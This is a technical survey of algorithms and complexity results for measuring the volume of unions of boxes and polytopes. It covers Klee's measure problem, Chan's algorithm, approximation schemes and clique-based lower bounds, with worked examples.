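# Measuring the volume of unions of polytopes and boxes

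## What is measured and why overlap matters

The volume of a union of boxes or polytopes is the size of the region that at least one of them covers, so a point that lies in three pieces counts only once. For boxes, computing this volume is called Klee's measure problem, after the mathematician Victor Klee, who posed it in 1977 for intervals on a line. *Estimating Size of the Union of Sets in Streaming Model* (Meel, Vinodchandran and Chakraborty, 2026) describes how the same task arises in database queries, software test coverage and the reliability of networks whose links can fail.

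The problem also arises in the verification of neural networks. For a network built from ReLU neurons, the inputs on which the network breaks a required property form a union of polytopes, and the volume of that union measures how much of the input space is unsafe. The pieces need not overlap. Since overlap is a large part of what makes unions hard to measure, the network case looks easy, though it may not be.

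### Pieces, unions and depth

A box in d dimensions is a product of d intervals, [a_1, b_1] × … × [a_d, b_d], so its sides are parallel to the axes. A polytope is a bounded set defined by finitely many linear inequalities, each of the form c·x ≤ b for a vector c and a number b. An inequality contributes one facet, a flat face of dimension d − 1, if removing it would change the set, and m is the number of facets. A box is a polytope with m = 2d, since each interval has a lower and an upper limit.

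One can also describe a polytope by its corners. *Some Algorithmic Problems in Polytope Theory*, by Kaibel and Pfetsch, treats both forms, which can differ enormously in length. For example, a cube in 50 dimensions has 100 facets and 2^50 corners. In verification, the constraints are given and the corners are unknown, so the inequality form is the natural one.

Volume means length in one dimension, area in two, and the corresponding measure in d dimensions. A set of lower dimension has volume zero, so two rectangles that share only an edge count as disjoint when we measure them.

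Now take n pieces. Write V for the sum of their separate volumes and U for the volume of their union. The depth k(x) of a point x is the number of pieces that contain it. Three boxes in the plane are enough to show how these quantities differ:

- A = [0,4] × [0,2], with area 8
- B = [0,2] × [0,4], with area 8
- C = [1,3] × [1,3], with area 4

The areas add up to V = 20. But A and B share the square [0,2] × [0,2], so together they cover an L-shape of area 8 + 8 − 4 = 12. All of C lies inside that L except its upper right quarter, [2,3] × [2,3], which adds 1. The union therefore has area U = 13.

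Sorting the points by depth accounts for the gap. Let r_k be the volume of the points at depth exactly k.

| Depth k | Where the points lie | r_k | k·r_k |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 in A alone, 3 in B alone, 1 in C alone | 7 | 7 |
| 2 | 3 in A and B, 1 in A and C, 1 in B and C | 5 | 10 |
| 3 | the square [1,2] × [1,2] | 1 | 3 |
| Total | | U = 13 | V = 20 |

The two totals are instances of general identities:

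V = Σ k·r_k  and  U = Σ r_k, with k running from 1 to n.

The volume of a piece is the integral of a function equal to 1 on the piece and 0 elsewhere. Adding these functions over all pieces gives the depth k(x), so V is the integral of k(x). Grouping the points by depth gives the first equation, V = Σ k·r_k. The second, U = Σ r_k, holds because every point of the union has exactly one depth, so the groups split the union without overlap. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives the excess, V − U = Σ (k − 1)·r_k, which is 5 + 2 = 7 in the example.

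V alone determines only that U lies between V/n and V. U equals V when the pieces are disjoint and V/n when they all coincide. For example, a thousand coincident unit cubes have V = 1000 and U = 1.

For boxes, Barbay, Pérez-Lantero and Rojas-Ledesma (2017), in *Depth Distribution in High Dimensions*, call the list r_1, …, r_n the depth distribution. Dividing each entry by U gives a probability distribution. In the example, a uniformly random point of the union has depth 1 with probability 7/13, depth 2 with probability 5/13 and depth 3 with probability 1/13. The full list contains more information than is needed to find U, and their algorithm for computing it is about √n·log n times slower than the best one they cite for U alone.

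Unions are also harder to measure because they often lack convexity. A set is convex if it contains the whole segment between any two of its points. Every polytope is convex, but a union of polytopes usually isn't. In the example, the corner (4,2) belongs to A and the corner (2,4) to B, but the segment between them passes through (3.5, 2.5), which is in none of the three boxes. The standard methods for estimating the volume of a single body in high dimensions depend on convexity, so they can't be applied directly to the union. Banerjee, Bal and colleagues (2026) name both this difficulty and the unreliable sum in *Estimating the Volume of a Union of Convex Bodies*.

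### Exact and approximate answers

Much of what researchers know about the difficulty of volume comes from counting problems in logic. A Boolean formula combines variables that are either true or false. It is in disjunctive normal form (DNF) if it is an OR of ANDs, and in conjunctive normal form (CNF) if it is an AND of ORs. With two variables,

(x ∧ ¬y) ∨ (¬x ∧ y) is a DNF formula, and (x ∨ y) ∧ (¬x ∨ ¬y) is a CNF formula.

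Both are true exactly when one variable is true and the other false.

Each AND in a DNF formula is a term. A term fixes some variables and leaves the others free, so the assignments that satisfy it form a discrete version of a box, and these boxes can overlap. For example, the DNF formula x ∨ y has two terms of one variable each, and three of the four possible assignments satisfy it. Each term holds for two assignments, so adding the terms' counts gives 4, because the assignment that makes both variables true is counted twice.

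The class #P (read "sharp P") consists of the problems of counting solutions where a computer can check any proposed solution in time polynomial in the length of the input. A problem is #P-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every problem in #P. Such an algorithm would also determine whether any solution exists, and so would prove P = NP, which few researchers believe. Counting the satisfying assignments of a formula exactly is #P-hard for both DNF and CNF. The negation of a DNF formula in d variables is a CNF formula, and the two counts add to 2^d, so either count can be computed from the other.

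Where exact computation is out of reach, the usual substitute is an (ε, δ)-approximation, a random estimate Û with

Pr[(1 − ε)U ≤ Û ≤ (1 + ε)U] ≥ 1 − δ.

For the three boxes, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05 mean that the estimate must fall between 11.7 and 14.3 in at least 95% of runs. The plain sum V = 20 is off by 54%. The error is relative to U, which is a stricter requirement than the same bound on absolute error when U is small. If the unsafe inputs fill a millionth of a domain of volume 1, an estimate of zero has an absolute error of only one millionth but a relative error of 100%.

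A fully polynomial randomized approximation scheme (FPRAS) is a randomized algorithm that computes an (ε, δ)-approximation in time polynomial in the input size, 1/ε and log(1/δ). Many papers fix the success probability at a constant. Bringmann and Friedrich (2018), in *Approximating the volume of unions and intersections of high-dimensional geometric objects*, use 3/4. Repeating the algorithm and taking the median of the results raises this probability to 1 − δ. The median misses the target range only if at least half of the runs do, and the probability of that falls exponentially with the number of runs, so the number of runs needed grows only logarithmically in 1/δ.

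The two kinds of formula differ once approximation is allowed. According to *Model Counting meets F0 Estimation* (2021), DNF counting has an FPRAS, which Richard Karp and Michael Luby found first, while even approximate counting is NP-hard for CNF. The CNF case is hard because a relative approximation is zero exactly when the true count is zero, so it would decide whether the formula has any solution.

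Subtraction no longer helps either, because a small relative error in a large number can be a very large relative error in its complement. *On Hashing-Based Approaches to Approximate DNF-Counting* (2017) makes this point in general terms. Suppose a DNF formula in 50 variables is true for all but one of its roughly 10^15 assignments. An estimate within 1% can be off by 10^13, so it can't be used to tell whether the negated formula has one solution or none.

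### The volume of a single piece

The volume of a box is the product of its side lengths, (b_1 − a_1)·…·(b_d − a_d), which takes d subtractions and d − 1 multiplications. Polytopes have no comparably simple formula. Martin Dyer and Alan Frieze proved in 1988 that computing the exact volume of a polytope from its inequalities is #P-hard. *Deterministic Volume Estimation of Truncated Hypercubes* (Gunluk, 2026) restates the theorem to show that the problem is hard even for a unit cube cut by a single inequality, a·x ≤ b, with integer coefficients. The volume of this cut cube is the probability that a random point of the unit cube satisfies the inequality.

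For positive coefficients a classical formula gives this volume as

1/(d!·a_1·…·a_d) · Σ_S (−1)^|S| · max(0, b − Σ_{i∈S} a_i)^d,

where S runs over all subsets of the d coordinates. With d = 2, a = (1,1) and b = 1 only the empty subset contributes, and the result is 1/2, the area of a triangle. In general the sum has 2^d terms. That alone wouldn't exclude a shortcut, but the theorem of Dyer and Frieze implies that a polynomial-time shortcut would solve every problem in #P.

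The volume of a polytope is hard to compute in high dimensions. Kaibel and Pfetsch note that if d is fixed, one can, in polynomial time, list the corners, cut the polytope into simplices (the d-dimensional counterparts of triangles) and add up their volumes. But the number of corners can grow like m^⌊d/2⌋, so this method suits only small d.

Estimating volume by sampling from a surrounding box fails in high dimensions, because the body may fill only a tiny fraction of the box. In 20 dimensions, a ball fills about 2.5 × 10^−8 of the smallest cube that encloses it. Dyer, Frieze and Ravi Kannan avoided this problem in the first FPRAS for the volume of convex bodies. Their algorithm uses a chain of nested bodies that starts from one of known volume, such as a small ball, and ends at the body in question. If each body has at most twice the volume of the one before, then at least half of the uniformly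 random points in the larger body land in the smaller, and a moderate number of samples gives the ratio of their volumes accurately. The algorithm multiplies the starting volume by these ratios to get the estimate. It generates the random points with a random walk inside each body.

Later algorithms keep this plan and improve its parts. Zhang (2026), in *Improved Upper and Lower Bounds for Quantum Convex-Body Volume Estimation*, gives the best classical query count as Õ(d^{7/2} + d³/ε²), where each query tests whether a point lies in the body and Õ hides logarithmic factors. For d = 100 and ε = 0.1, the two terms are 10^7 and 10^8, before constants and logarithms. The count is polynomial, but it is still far more work than multiplying the 100 side lengths of a single box.

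Algorithms for unions often treat the pieces through oracles, subroutines that each return one kind of information about a piece. Bringmann and Friedrich use three: the volume of the piece, a uniformly random point in it, and whether it contains a given point. For a box, all three are exact and take time proportional to d. For a polytope, the membership test is exact and fast because it only evaluates m inequalities. In high dimensions, random walks provide the polytope's volume and random points, but only approximately.

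### Explicit lists and implicit descriptions

So far, each union has been given as an explicit list of n boxes or polytopes. An implicit description determines a union without listing its pieces, and it can be far shorter than the list. For example, the CNF formula (x_1 ∨ y_1) ∧ … ∧ (x_50 ∨ y_50) has 50 clauses, but multiplying it out into a DNF formula produces 2^50 terms, one for each way of choosing a variable from every clause. If linear inequalities replace the variables, the points that satisfy the formula form a union of polytopes, as Banerjee and colleagues point out.

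A ReLU network is an implicit description too. A ReLU neuron computes s, a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, and outputs max(0, s). It is on if s > 0 and off otherwise. For a network with N such neurons, the activation pattern of an input records which neurons are on, and an activation region is the set of all inputs with the same pattern. Once the pattern is fixed, each neuron either passes s on unchanged or outputs zero, so the whole network reduces to an affine function, which is a linear function plus a constant. Each neuron's on or off condition also becomes a linear inequality in the input, so each region is a convex set defined by at most N inequalities. Since every input has exactly one pattern, the regions are disjoint and together fill the input space. Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025) derive these properties in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions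 in ReLU Neural Networks*.

The violating set is the set of inputs in a bounded domain, usually a box, for which the network violates a stated property. Suppose the property is that the output stays below 1. Within one activation region, "the output is at least 1" is one more linear inequality. Together, this inequality and those for the region and the domain define a polytope, apart from boundary points of volume zero. The violating set is the union of these polytopes over all activation patterns. It can be non-convex even with only two neurons. For example, max(0, x) + max(0, −x) equals |x|, which on the domain [−2, 2] is at least 1 only on [−2, −1] and [1, 2].

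This description resembles CNF. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) writes each neuron as a choice between two cases, either s ≤ 0 with output 0 or s ≥ 0 with output s. The network is an AND of N such choices, and multiplying them out lists its activation regions. There are at most 2^N patterns, and many are impossible for any input, but *PREMAP* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) still describes computing such sets exactly as intractable at scale, because the number of patterns grows exponentially with the number of neurons. Every point of the violating set has depth 1 with respect to the activation regions, so V = U and overlap needs no correction. The volume is therefore a sum with one term for each region that contains violations, and each term is the volume of a polytope in inequality form.

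## Exact volume of a union of boxes by sweeping and dividing space

A single box is easy to measure, so a union of boxes is difficult only because the boxes can overlap. On a line or in the plane, correcting for overlap takes little more time than sorting. For n arbitrary boxes in d ≥ 3 dimensions, the fastest exact algorithm takes time proportional to n^{d/2}, which is practical only for small d.

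### Sweeping the line and the plane

Klee's algorithm of 1977 computes the length of a union of n intervals. It sorts the 2n endpoints and scans them from left to right with a counter that rises by 1 at each left endpoint and falls by 1 at each right endpoint. Between consecutive endpoints the counter equals the depth k(x), and the algorithm adds up the lengths of the gaps where it is above zero. For [0,2], [1,3] and [5,6], the counter is 1, 2, 1, 0 and 1 on gaps of length 1, 1, 1, 2 and 1, so the union has length 4. Sorting takes O(n log n) steps, meaning at most a constant times n log n, and the scan takes O(n). Klee asked whether a faster algorithm exists. Michael Fredman and Bruce Weide showed in 1978 that no algorithm that decides what to do by comparing linear expressions in the endpoints can improve on O(n log n).

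Later in 1977 Jon Bentley extended the method to rectangles by sweeping a vertical line across the plane. The line crosses each rectangle in an interval, and the set of intervals changes only when the line reaches the left or right side of a rectangle. Between these events the covered length of the line is constant, so the area of the union in each strip is that length times the strip's width. Rerunning Klee's algorithm at each of the 2n events would take O(n² log n) time. Bentley instead kept the intervals in a segment tree, which updates the covered length in O(log n) time at each event.

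The rectangles' lower and upper sides cut the vertical axis into at most 2n − 1 elementary intervals. These are the leaves of a balanced binary tree, in which each higher node stands for the union of its two children's intervals. Every node stores two numbers:

- a counter of the rectangles currently assigned to the node
- the length covered within the node's interval by rectangles assigned to the node or to anything below it

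Inserting or deleting a rectangle with vertical extent [a,b] changes the counters of the nodes that lie inside [a,b] but whose parents do not. Each level of the tree has at most two such nodes, because of any three adjacent nodes inside [a,b], the middle one shares a parent with one of its neighbours, and that parent also lies inside [a,b]. The tree has about log₂(2n) levels, so each update changes O(log n) counters. A node's covered length is its full length if its counter is above zero. Otherwise it is the sum of its children's covered lengths, or zero for a leaf. Only the changed nodes and their ancestors need new values, and there are O(log n) of those too. The root then holds the covered length of the whole line.

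For the three boxes of the running example, A = [0,4] × [0,2], B = [0,2] × [0,4] and C = [1,3] × [1,3], the leaves are [0,1], [1,2], [2,3] and [3,4]. A goes to the node above the first two leaves, B to the root, and C to the two middle leaves.

| Strip | Boxes on the line | Covered length | Area |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 < x < 1 | A, B | 4 | 4 |
| 1 < x < 2 | A, B, C | 4 | 4 |
| 2 < x < 3 | A, C | 3 | 3 |
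| 3 < x < 4 | A | 2 | 2 |
| Total | | | 13 |

At x = 2 the line leaves B, and the root's counter drops to zero. The root's covered length becomes 3, with 2 from the left child, which A covers completely, and 1 from the right child, where C covers the leaf [2,3].

The sweep makes 2n updates and takes O(n log n) time. It never constructs the outline of the union, which can have far more edges than the input. For example, n/2 horizontal strips crossing n/2 vertical ones leave about n²/4 holes.

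In three dimensions, sweeping a plane reduces the problem to 2n planar ones and takes O(n² log n) time in total. Repeating the reduction gives O(n^{d−1} log n) in d dimensions, and in 1981 Jan van Leeuwen and Derick Wood removed the logarithmic factor for d ≥ 3. Consecutive cross-sections differ by only one box, so recomputing each from scratch repeats most of the work.

### Cells in which every box is a slab

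In 1988 Mark Overmars and Chee Yap found a way to reuse that work. Their algorithm still sweeps along one axis, but it divides the cross-section into cells so that the boxes look simple inside each one. A box is a slab in a cell if it spans the cell in every direction but one. In a planar cell, a slab is a vertical or horizontal band running from one side to the other.

Slabs are easy to measure because their directions don't interact. Suppose a cell is 10 wide and 10 high, the vertical slabs cover 3 units of its width and the horizontal slabs cover 4 units of its height. A point is uncovered exactly when its horizontal coordinate avoids the vertical slabs and its vertical coordinate avoids the horizontal ones. The uncovered area is therefore (10 − 3)·(10 − 4) = 42, and the slabs cover the other 58. In general, a cell with side lengths L_i, in which the slabs orthogonal to axis i cover a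 length p_i of that axis, has covered volume

∏ L_i − ∏ (L_i − p_i).

Each p_i is the length of a union of intervals, which a segment tree updates in O(log n) time. The uncovered region may consist of many small rectangles, but the formula uses only one number per axis.

The remaining task is to find such cells without making too many. Bringmann, in *Klee's Measure Problem on Fat Boxes in Time O(n^{(d+2)/3})*, builds a partition of this kind one axis at a time. For rectangles in the plane, the construction with Overmars and Yap's cell sizes is as follows. First cut the plane into O(√n) vertical strips, each with at most √n vertical sides in its interior. Then cut each strip horizontally in two ways:

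- at the top and bottom of every rectangle that has a vertical side inside the strip, which takes at most 2√n cuts
- at O(√n) further heights, so that at most √n horizontal sides of the other rectangles fall inside any one cell

No cell now has a rectangle's corner in its interior, so any rectangle that partly covers a cell is a slab there. The plane has O(n) cells, and each contains O(√n) slabs.

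In three dimensions, this gives O(n^{3/2}) pairs of a cell and a slab. During the sweep, each slab enters its cell once and leaves it once, and each event takes O(log n) time, so the total is O(n^{3/2} log n). Boxes that cover entire cells do not increase this bound, because a tree over the cells handles them with counters, much as Bentley's tree does. In d dimensions, the cross-section has d − 1 axes, each cut into O(√n) parts. This gives O(n^{(d−1)/2}) cells with O(√n) slabs each, and a total time of O(n^{d/2} log n).

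### Chan's algorithm

Timothy Chan made the first improvement on this bound, a tiny one, in *A (slightly) faster algorithm for Klee's measure problem* (2010). He replaced the factor log n with 2^{O(log* n)}, where log* n is the number of times one must take the logarithm of n before the result is at most 1, which is no more than 5 for any n up to 2^65536. In *Klee's Measure Problem Made Easy* (2013), Chan removed the extra factor for d ≥ 3 with a much simpler algorithm that uses no sweep and no data structure that changes over time.

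The algorithm computes the volume that the boxes leave uncovered inside a cell. It begins with one cell that encloses all the boxes, and subtracting the result from the volume of that cell gives U. For each cell it takes four steps:

1. Find the boxes that are slabs in the cell, compute the union of their intervals on each axis with Klee's scan, and discard them.
2. Contract the space by cutting the covered intervals out of each axis and closing the gaps.
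3. Cut the contracted cell in two.
4. Repeat the procedure on each half with the boxes that meet it, and add the two results. Once only a constant number of boxes remain, compute the answer directly.

Contraction preserves the uncovered volume because it removes only covered space. In the running example, the enclosing square is [0,4] × [0,4], A is a horizontal slab and B is a vertical one. Removing [0,2] from both axes leaves a square of side 2, where what remains of C is a unit square in one corner. Without dividing the square any further, we find that the uncovered area is 4 − 1 = 3, so U = 16 − 3 = 13.

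The running time depends on how many boxes remain after contraction. A ridge is a face of dimension d − 2, which is a corner in the plane and an edge in three dimensions. It lies where two facets of a box meet and has fixed coordinates on two axes. A box that remains after step 1 has a facet inside the cell in at least two directions, so it also has a ridge inside the cell. After contraction there are therefore at most as many boxes as ridges, and reducing the number of ridges also reduces the number of boxes.

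Suppose each cut halves the ridges that are orthogonal to the axis being cut, and the algorithm takes the axes in turn. After d cuts there are 2^d cells. Each ridge is orthogonal to two axes, so two of the d cuts put it on one side only, and each cell keeps about a quarter of the ridges. To make the count exact at every cut, Chan gives a ridge orthogonal to axes i and j the weight 2^{(i+j)/d}, which lies between 1 and 4. The algorithm always cuts across axis 1, at the weighted median of the ridges orthogonal to it. It then renumbers the axes, so that axis 1 becomes axis d and every other number falls by 1. This has two effects on the weights in each half:

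- A ridge not orthogonal to the old axis 1 has both of its numbers lowered by 1, so its weight falls by a factor of 2^{2/d}.
- For ridges orthogonal to the old axis 1 and some axis j, the sum 1 + j becomes d + j − 1, which multiplies the weight by 2^{(d−2)/d}. But the median cut leaves only half of their total weight on each side, and 2^{(d−2)/d}/2 is again 2^{−2/d}.

Each half thus inherits the total weight divided by 2^{2/d}. The scans in one cell take linear time if the algorithm sorts all the coordinates once at the start. Writing T(n) for the time on a cell of total weight n, which is initially proportional to the number of boxes, we get

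T(n) = 2T(n/2^{2/d}) + O(n).

After ℓ rounds of cutting there are 2^ℓ cells, each of weight n/2^{2ℓ/d}. Scanning them all costs a constant times

2^ℓ · n/2^{2ℓ/d} = n · 2^{ℓ(1−2/d)}.

The recursion ends when the weight in each cell is constant, after about (d/2)·log₂ n rounds. If d ≥ 3, the exponent 1 − 2/d is positive, so the time per round grows geometrically and the last round determines the total up to a constant factor. Substituting ℓ = (d/2)·log₂ n gives n · n^{d/2−1} = n^{d/2}. If d = 2, each of the log₂ n rounds takes O(n) time, which gives Bentley's bound of O(n log n). The algorithm uses memory linear in n because it finishes one half before it starts the other.

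The same recursion finds the greatest depth of any point if its first step records how many slabs cover each part of each axis instead of contracting the slabs away. Chan also shows that for integer coordinates and d ≥ 5, the time to compute the volume falls to n^{d/2}/(log n)^{d/2−2}, up to factors of log log n. This version stops the recursion when slightly fewer than log n boxes remain in a cell. The uncovered volume of such a cell is a polynomial in its coordinates, and cells whose coordinates come in the same order share a polynomial. The algorithm reduces the coordinates modulo several small primes, looks up the polynomial's values in precomputed tables, and recovers the true value with the Chinese remainder theorem. The speedup is mainly of theoretical interest.

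### Cubes and boxes that share a corner

Restricting the shape of the boxes can lower the exponent from d/2 to about d/3. The most useful case in practice is when all boxes share a corner, which is used to compute the hypervolume indicator in multi-objective optimization. Suppose a search has found several designs, each with d scores, where higher is better. A design with scores b_1, …, b_d is at least as good as every point of the box [0,b_1] × … × [0,b_d]. The hypervolume indicator is the volume of the union of these boxes, and it rates the whole set of designs with one number. Two designs with scores (4,2) and (2,4) produce the boxes A and B and an indicator of 12. Adding a compromise design with scores (3,3) raises it to 13, while adding one with scores (1,1) changes nothing because both original designs are better on every score.

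In the table, a fat box is one whose longest side is at most a constant multiple of its shortest.

| Boxes | Time | Property exploited |
|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary, d ≥ 3 | O(n^{d/2}) | None |
| Same lower limits on two axes, d ≥ 3 | O(n^{(d−1)/2} log² n) | Only the upper limits vary on those axes |
| Cubes of any size, and fat boxes, d ≥ 3 | Õ(n^{(d+1)/3}) | A cube's side is equally long in every direction |
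| Cubes of one size, and fat boxes of similar size, d ≥ 4 | Õ(n^{d/3}) | In a grid cell, at most one limit per axis is visible |
| Shared corner, d ≥ 4 | Õ(n^{d/3}) | Only one limit per axis varies |
| Shared corner, d = 3 | O(n log n) | The union's outline has size proportional to n |

The three Õ bounds are Chan's. The bound for boxes with the same lower limits on two axes comes from Hakan Yıldız and Subhash Suri.

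When the boxes share a corner, a box with facets in only two directions inside a cell looks like a quadrant, x_i ≤ a and x_j ≤ b. The union of quadrants for the same pair of axes is a staircase, which a single step function describes. Chan's algorithm for this case simplifies staircases as well as slabs. Staircases for different pairs of axes interact, so the algorithm treats them as conditions on an integral and integrates out one variable at a time. The remaining boxes have facets in at least three directions, so the algorithm counts faces of dimension d − 3 instead of ridges. Each cut then divides the total weight by 2^{3/d} instead of 2^{2/d}, and the exponent becomes d/3.

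Cubes of equal size reduce to almost the same case. In a grid with cells as wide as the cubes, each cube overlaps at most 2^d cells in positive volume. At most one of the cube's two bounds on each axis lies inside any given cell, so within that cell the cube acts as a corner. These corners may point in different directions, but Chan's algorithm allows for that.

Cubes of different sizes are harder, because a small cube can have two opposite facets inside the same cell. Suppose this happens along axis i, and the cube spans the cell in every direction except i and perhaps one other, j. The cube's side is then shorter than the cell along axis i and at least as long as the cell in each direction it spans. So the cell's longest direction must be i or j, and a cut across the longest direction always makes progress against such cubes. These additional cuts raise the exponent from d/3 to (d + 1)/3.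 In four dimensions this gives n^{5/3}, the first bound for cubes below n². Bringmann's earlier algorithm for fat boxes had exponent (d + 2)/3. For cubes in three dimensions, Agarwal, Kaplan and Sharir had achieved O(n^{4/3} log n), and Agarwal later lowered this to O(n log⁴ n), which is still better than Chan's general bound for cubes.

Computing the volume of a union of fat boxes takes only a constant factor more time than for cubes. If the longest side of a box is at most α times the shortest, ⌈α⌉^{d−1} cubes are enough to cover it exactly. The cubes may overlap, since overlaps don't change the volume of the union.

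*Bringing Order to Special Cases of Klee's Measure Problem* (Bringmann, 2013) shows that the shared-corner case is the easiest of these. An algorithm for equal cubes can solve it if every box is first extended past the shared corner until all its sides are as long as the largest coordinate. For the designs (4,2) and (2,4), this gives the squares [0,4] × [−2,2] and [−2,2] × [0,4], whose union has area 28. Adding the square [0,4] × [0,4] raises the area to 32, so the original boxes leave 4 of that square's 16 units uncovered and cover the other 12.

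The same paper turns arbitrary boxes into boxes that share a corner, which doubles the dimension. Each original axis becomes two because an interval [a,b] has two limits, while a box with a fixed corner has only one free limit per axis. A number x lies in [a,b] exactly when −x ≤ −a and x ≤ b, meaning that the point (−x, x) lies in a quadrant. Since these points form a line of zero area, Bringmann replaces it with a staircase of rectangles whose areas equal the lengths of the corresponding pieces of the original axis. The part of the staircase that the quadrants cover is then a difference between volumes of shared-corner unions. Applying Chan's shared-corner algorithm in 2d dimensions gives Õ(n^{2d/3}), which is slower than solving the original problem directly. This reduction would improve on n^{d/2} only with a shared-corner algorithm whose exponent in d dimensions is below d/4.

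### Where exact computation stops

Whether Chan's algorithm is usable for 10,000 arbitrary boxes depends on the dimension. The times below assume a billion steps per second and ignore constant factors.

| Dimension d | n^{d/2} for n = 10,000 | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10^6 | a thousandth of a second |
| 5 | 10^10 | 10 seconds |
| 10 | 10^20 | about 3,200 years |

Even with few boxes, the work grows quickly with dimension. A hundred boxes need 10^10 steps in ten dimensions, as many as 10,000 boxes in five, and 10^20 steps in twenty. If the boxes share a corner, the work for 10,000 boxes in ten dimensions falls to n^{10/3}, or about 2 × 10^13 steps. That takes six hours at the same speed, ignoring logarithmic factors.

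These figures are worst-case bounds, and boxes that overlap only locally can take far fewer steps. Suppose the 10,000 boxes in ten dimensions fall into 1,000 groups of ten, and boxes from different groups never overlap. Running the algorithm on every group takes 1,000 · 10^5 = 10^8 steps in total. Finding the groups by checking all pairs of boxes for overlap takes about 5 × 10^7 comparisons. When many boxes in high dimension overlap heavily, the practical choice is an approximate method, such as the one for boxes in *Approximating Klee's Measure and a Lower Bound for Union Volume Estimation*.

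Overmars and Yap achieved the exponent d/2 in 1988, and as of early December 2026 no published algorithm for arbitrary boxes improves on it. In November 2026, *The 3-Uniform Hyperclique Hypothesis is False* (Chan, Itakura and colleagues, 2026) and *The Hyperclique Hypothesis is False* (Fischer, 2026) refuted a hypothesis that had implied n^{3/2} was essentially optimal in three dimensions. But neither paper contains a faster algorithm for Klee's measure problem.

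## Lower bounds on exact computation and which still stand

Lower bounds are meant to explain why nobody has improved on the exponent d/2. The explanation is solid when the dimension grows with the input, because exact computation is then #P-hard. In a fixed dimension, most of the strong lower bounds depended on hypotheses about other problems, and several of those hypotheses were disproved in October and November 2026.

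### When the dimension grows

The time n^{d/2} is polynomial for each fixed d but exponential if d is part of the input. Bringmann and Friedrich proved that no exact algorithm is polynomial in both n and d unless P = NP. Their reduction translates the problem of counting the solutions of a monotone CNF formula, in which no variable is negated, into a volume computation, so a fast volume algorithm would also count the solutions. Making every variable true always satisfies such a formula, but counting all its solutions is #P-hard.

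A formula with d variables and n clauses can be turned into n boxes, one per clause, each with a corner at the origin. A clause's box has length 1 on the axes of the variables in the clause and length 2 on all other axes. Every box then lies in the cube [0,2]^d, which consists of 2^d unit cells. Each cell represents an assignment, in which a variable is true if the cell's lower corner has coordinate 1 on that variable's axis and false if it has coordinate 0. A clause's box contains a cell exactly when the cell's assignment makes all the clause's variables false and so violates the clause. The volume of the union is therefore the number of assignments that violate at least one clause.

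For example, the formula (x_1 ∨ x_2) ∧ (x_2 ∨ x_3) produces two boxes:

- [0,1] × [0,1] × [0,2], for the first clause
- [0,2] × [0,1] × [0,1], for the second clause

Each box has volume 2, and the two boxes share the unit cube at the origin, so their union has volume 3. Three of the eight assignments therefore violate a clause, and the other five satisfy the formula. Counting directly also gives five solutions, four with x_2 true and one with x_2 false and the other two variables true.

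This construction uses only the coordinates 0, 1 and 2, and each box's volume is a power of 2. The difficulty comes entirely from overlap, whereas computing the volume of even a single polytope is hard. Because all the boxes share a corner, computing the hypervolume indicator is also #P-hard. For arbitrary boxes, even deciding whether they leave any point of a cube uncovered is NP-hard.

The theorem is unconditional, but concluding from it that no polynomial-time algorithm exists requires assuming P ≠ NP. The refutations of autumn 2026 do not affect that assumption.

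### Cliques and combinatorial algorithms

For fixed d, #P-hardness gives no lower bound, since n^{d/2} is then polynomial. The only unconditional lower bound is Ω(n log n), which follows from Fredman and Weide's bound for intervals on a line and holds for the same kind of algorithm. It carries over to every dimension because giving every interval a side of length 1 on each additional axis turns it into a box of the same volume. *Adaptive Computation of the Klee's Measure in High Dimensions* notes that the bound is tight only for d = 1 and d = 2. In three dimensions, the gap between n log n and n^{3/2} remains.

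Conditional lower bounds address this gap by showing that a faster algorithm would refute some hypothesis. Chan found one in 2010 with a reduction from the problem of finding a clique, a set of vertices in a graph that are all adjacent to one another. To look for a clique of d vertices in a graph with n₀ vertices, the reduction divides the cube [0, n₀]^d into unit cells, each representing a choice of one vertex per axis. For every two axes and every two vertices that are not adjacent, it adds a box that covers all the cells with those vertices on those axes. A vertex counts as not adjacent to itself, so cells that repeat a vertex are covered too. The uncovered cells correspond exactly to the cliques of d vertices, with each clique appearing once for every order of its vertices.

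Suppose a graph has vertices 1 to 4 and edges 12, 13, 23 and 34, and d = 3. The cube has volume 64. Of the 16 ordered pairs of vertices, 8 are not adjacent, and there are three pairs of axes, so the construction uses 24 boxes of size 1 × 1 × 4. The only triangle, {1, 2, 3}, leaves 3! = 6 cells uncovered, so the union has volume 64 − 6 = 58.

In general, the number of boxes n is at most d²·n₀². For fixed d, an algorithm that computes the volume in time O(n^{d/2−ε}) would therefore find d-cliques in time O(n₀^{d−2ε}), polynomially faster than trying every set of d vertices. But fast matrix multiplication already achieves such a speedup, finding d-cliques in time O(n₀^{ωd/3}) when d is divisible by 3, where ω is the exponent in the time to multiply two square matrices. Fischer reports that OpenAI lowered the best upper bound on ω to 9/4 in October 2026.

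The reduction therefore relies on a hypothesis that excludes fast matrix multiplication. The Combinatorial k-Clique Hypothesis states that no combinatorial algorithm finds k-cliques in time O(n₀^{k−ε}), for any constants k ≥ 3 and ε > 0. Under this hypothesis, n^{d/2} is essentially the best possible time for combinatorial algorithms, even for deciding whether the boxes cover a cube. Chan (2023) acknowledges in *Minimum L_∞ Hausdorff Distance of Point Sets Under Translation* that "combinatorial" has no precise mathematical definition. Intuitively, it means avoiding fast matrix multiplication, as Chan's algorithm for Klee's measure problem does.

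This hypothesis had not been refuted as of early December 2026. *Separations Between Submodular-Like Graph Widths* (2026), from November, uses it to derive a lower bound for counting patterns in graphs. *Combinatorial Boolean Matrix Multiplication in n^3/2^{Ω(√log n)} Time* (2026), also from November, saves a factor that grows more slowly than any power of n, which is too little to refute the hypothesis. However, the lower bound for the volume of a union of boxes doesn't exclude an algebraic algorithm, and according to Fischer, the algorithms that refuted the major hypotheses of autumn 2026 are all algebraic.

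Gorbachev and Künnemann (2023) observe in *Combinatorial Designs Meet Hypercliques* that the same reduction gives a weaker lower bound, about n^{ωd/6}, for all algorithms if matrix multiplication is the best way to find cliques. With ω = 9/4, the exponent is 0.375d, which is only 1.125 in three dimensions.

### Hypercliques and the bounds that fell

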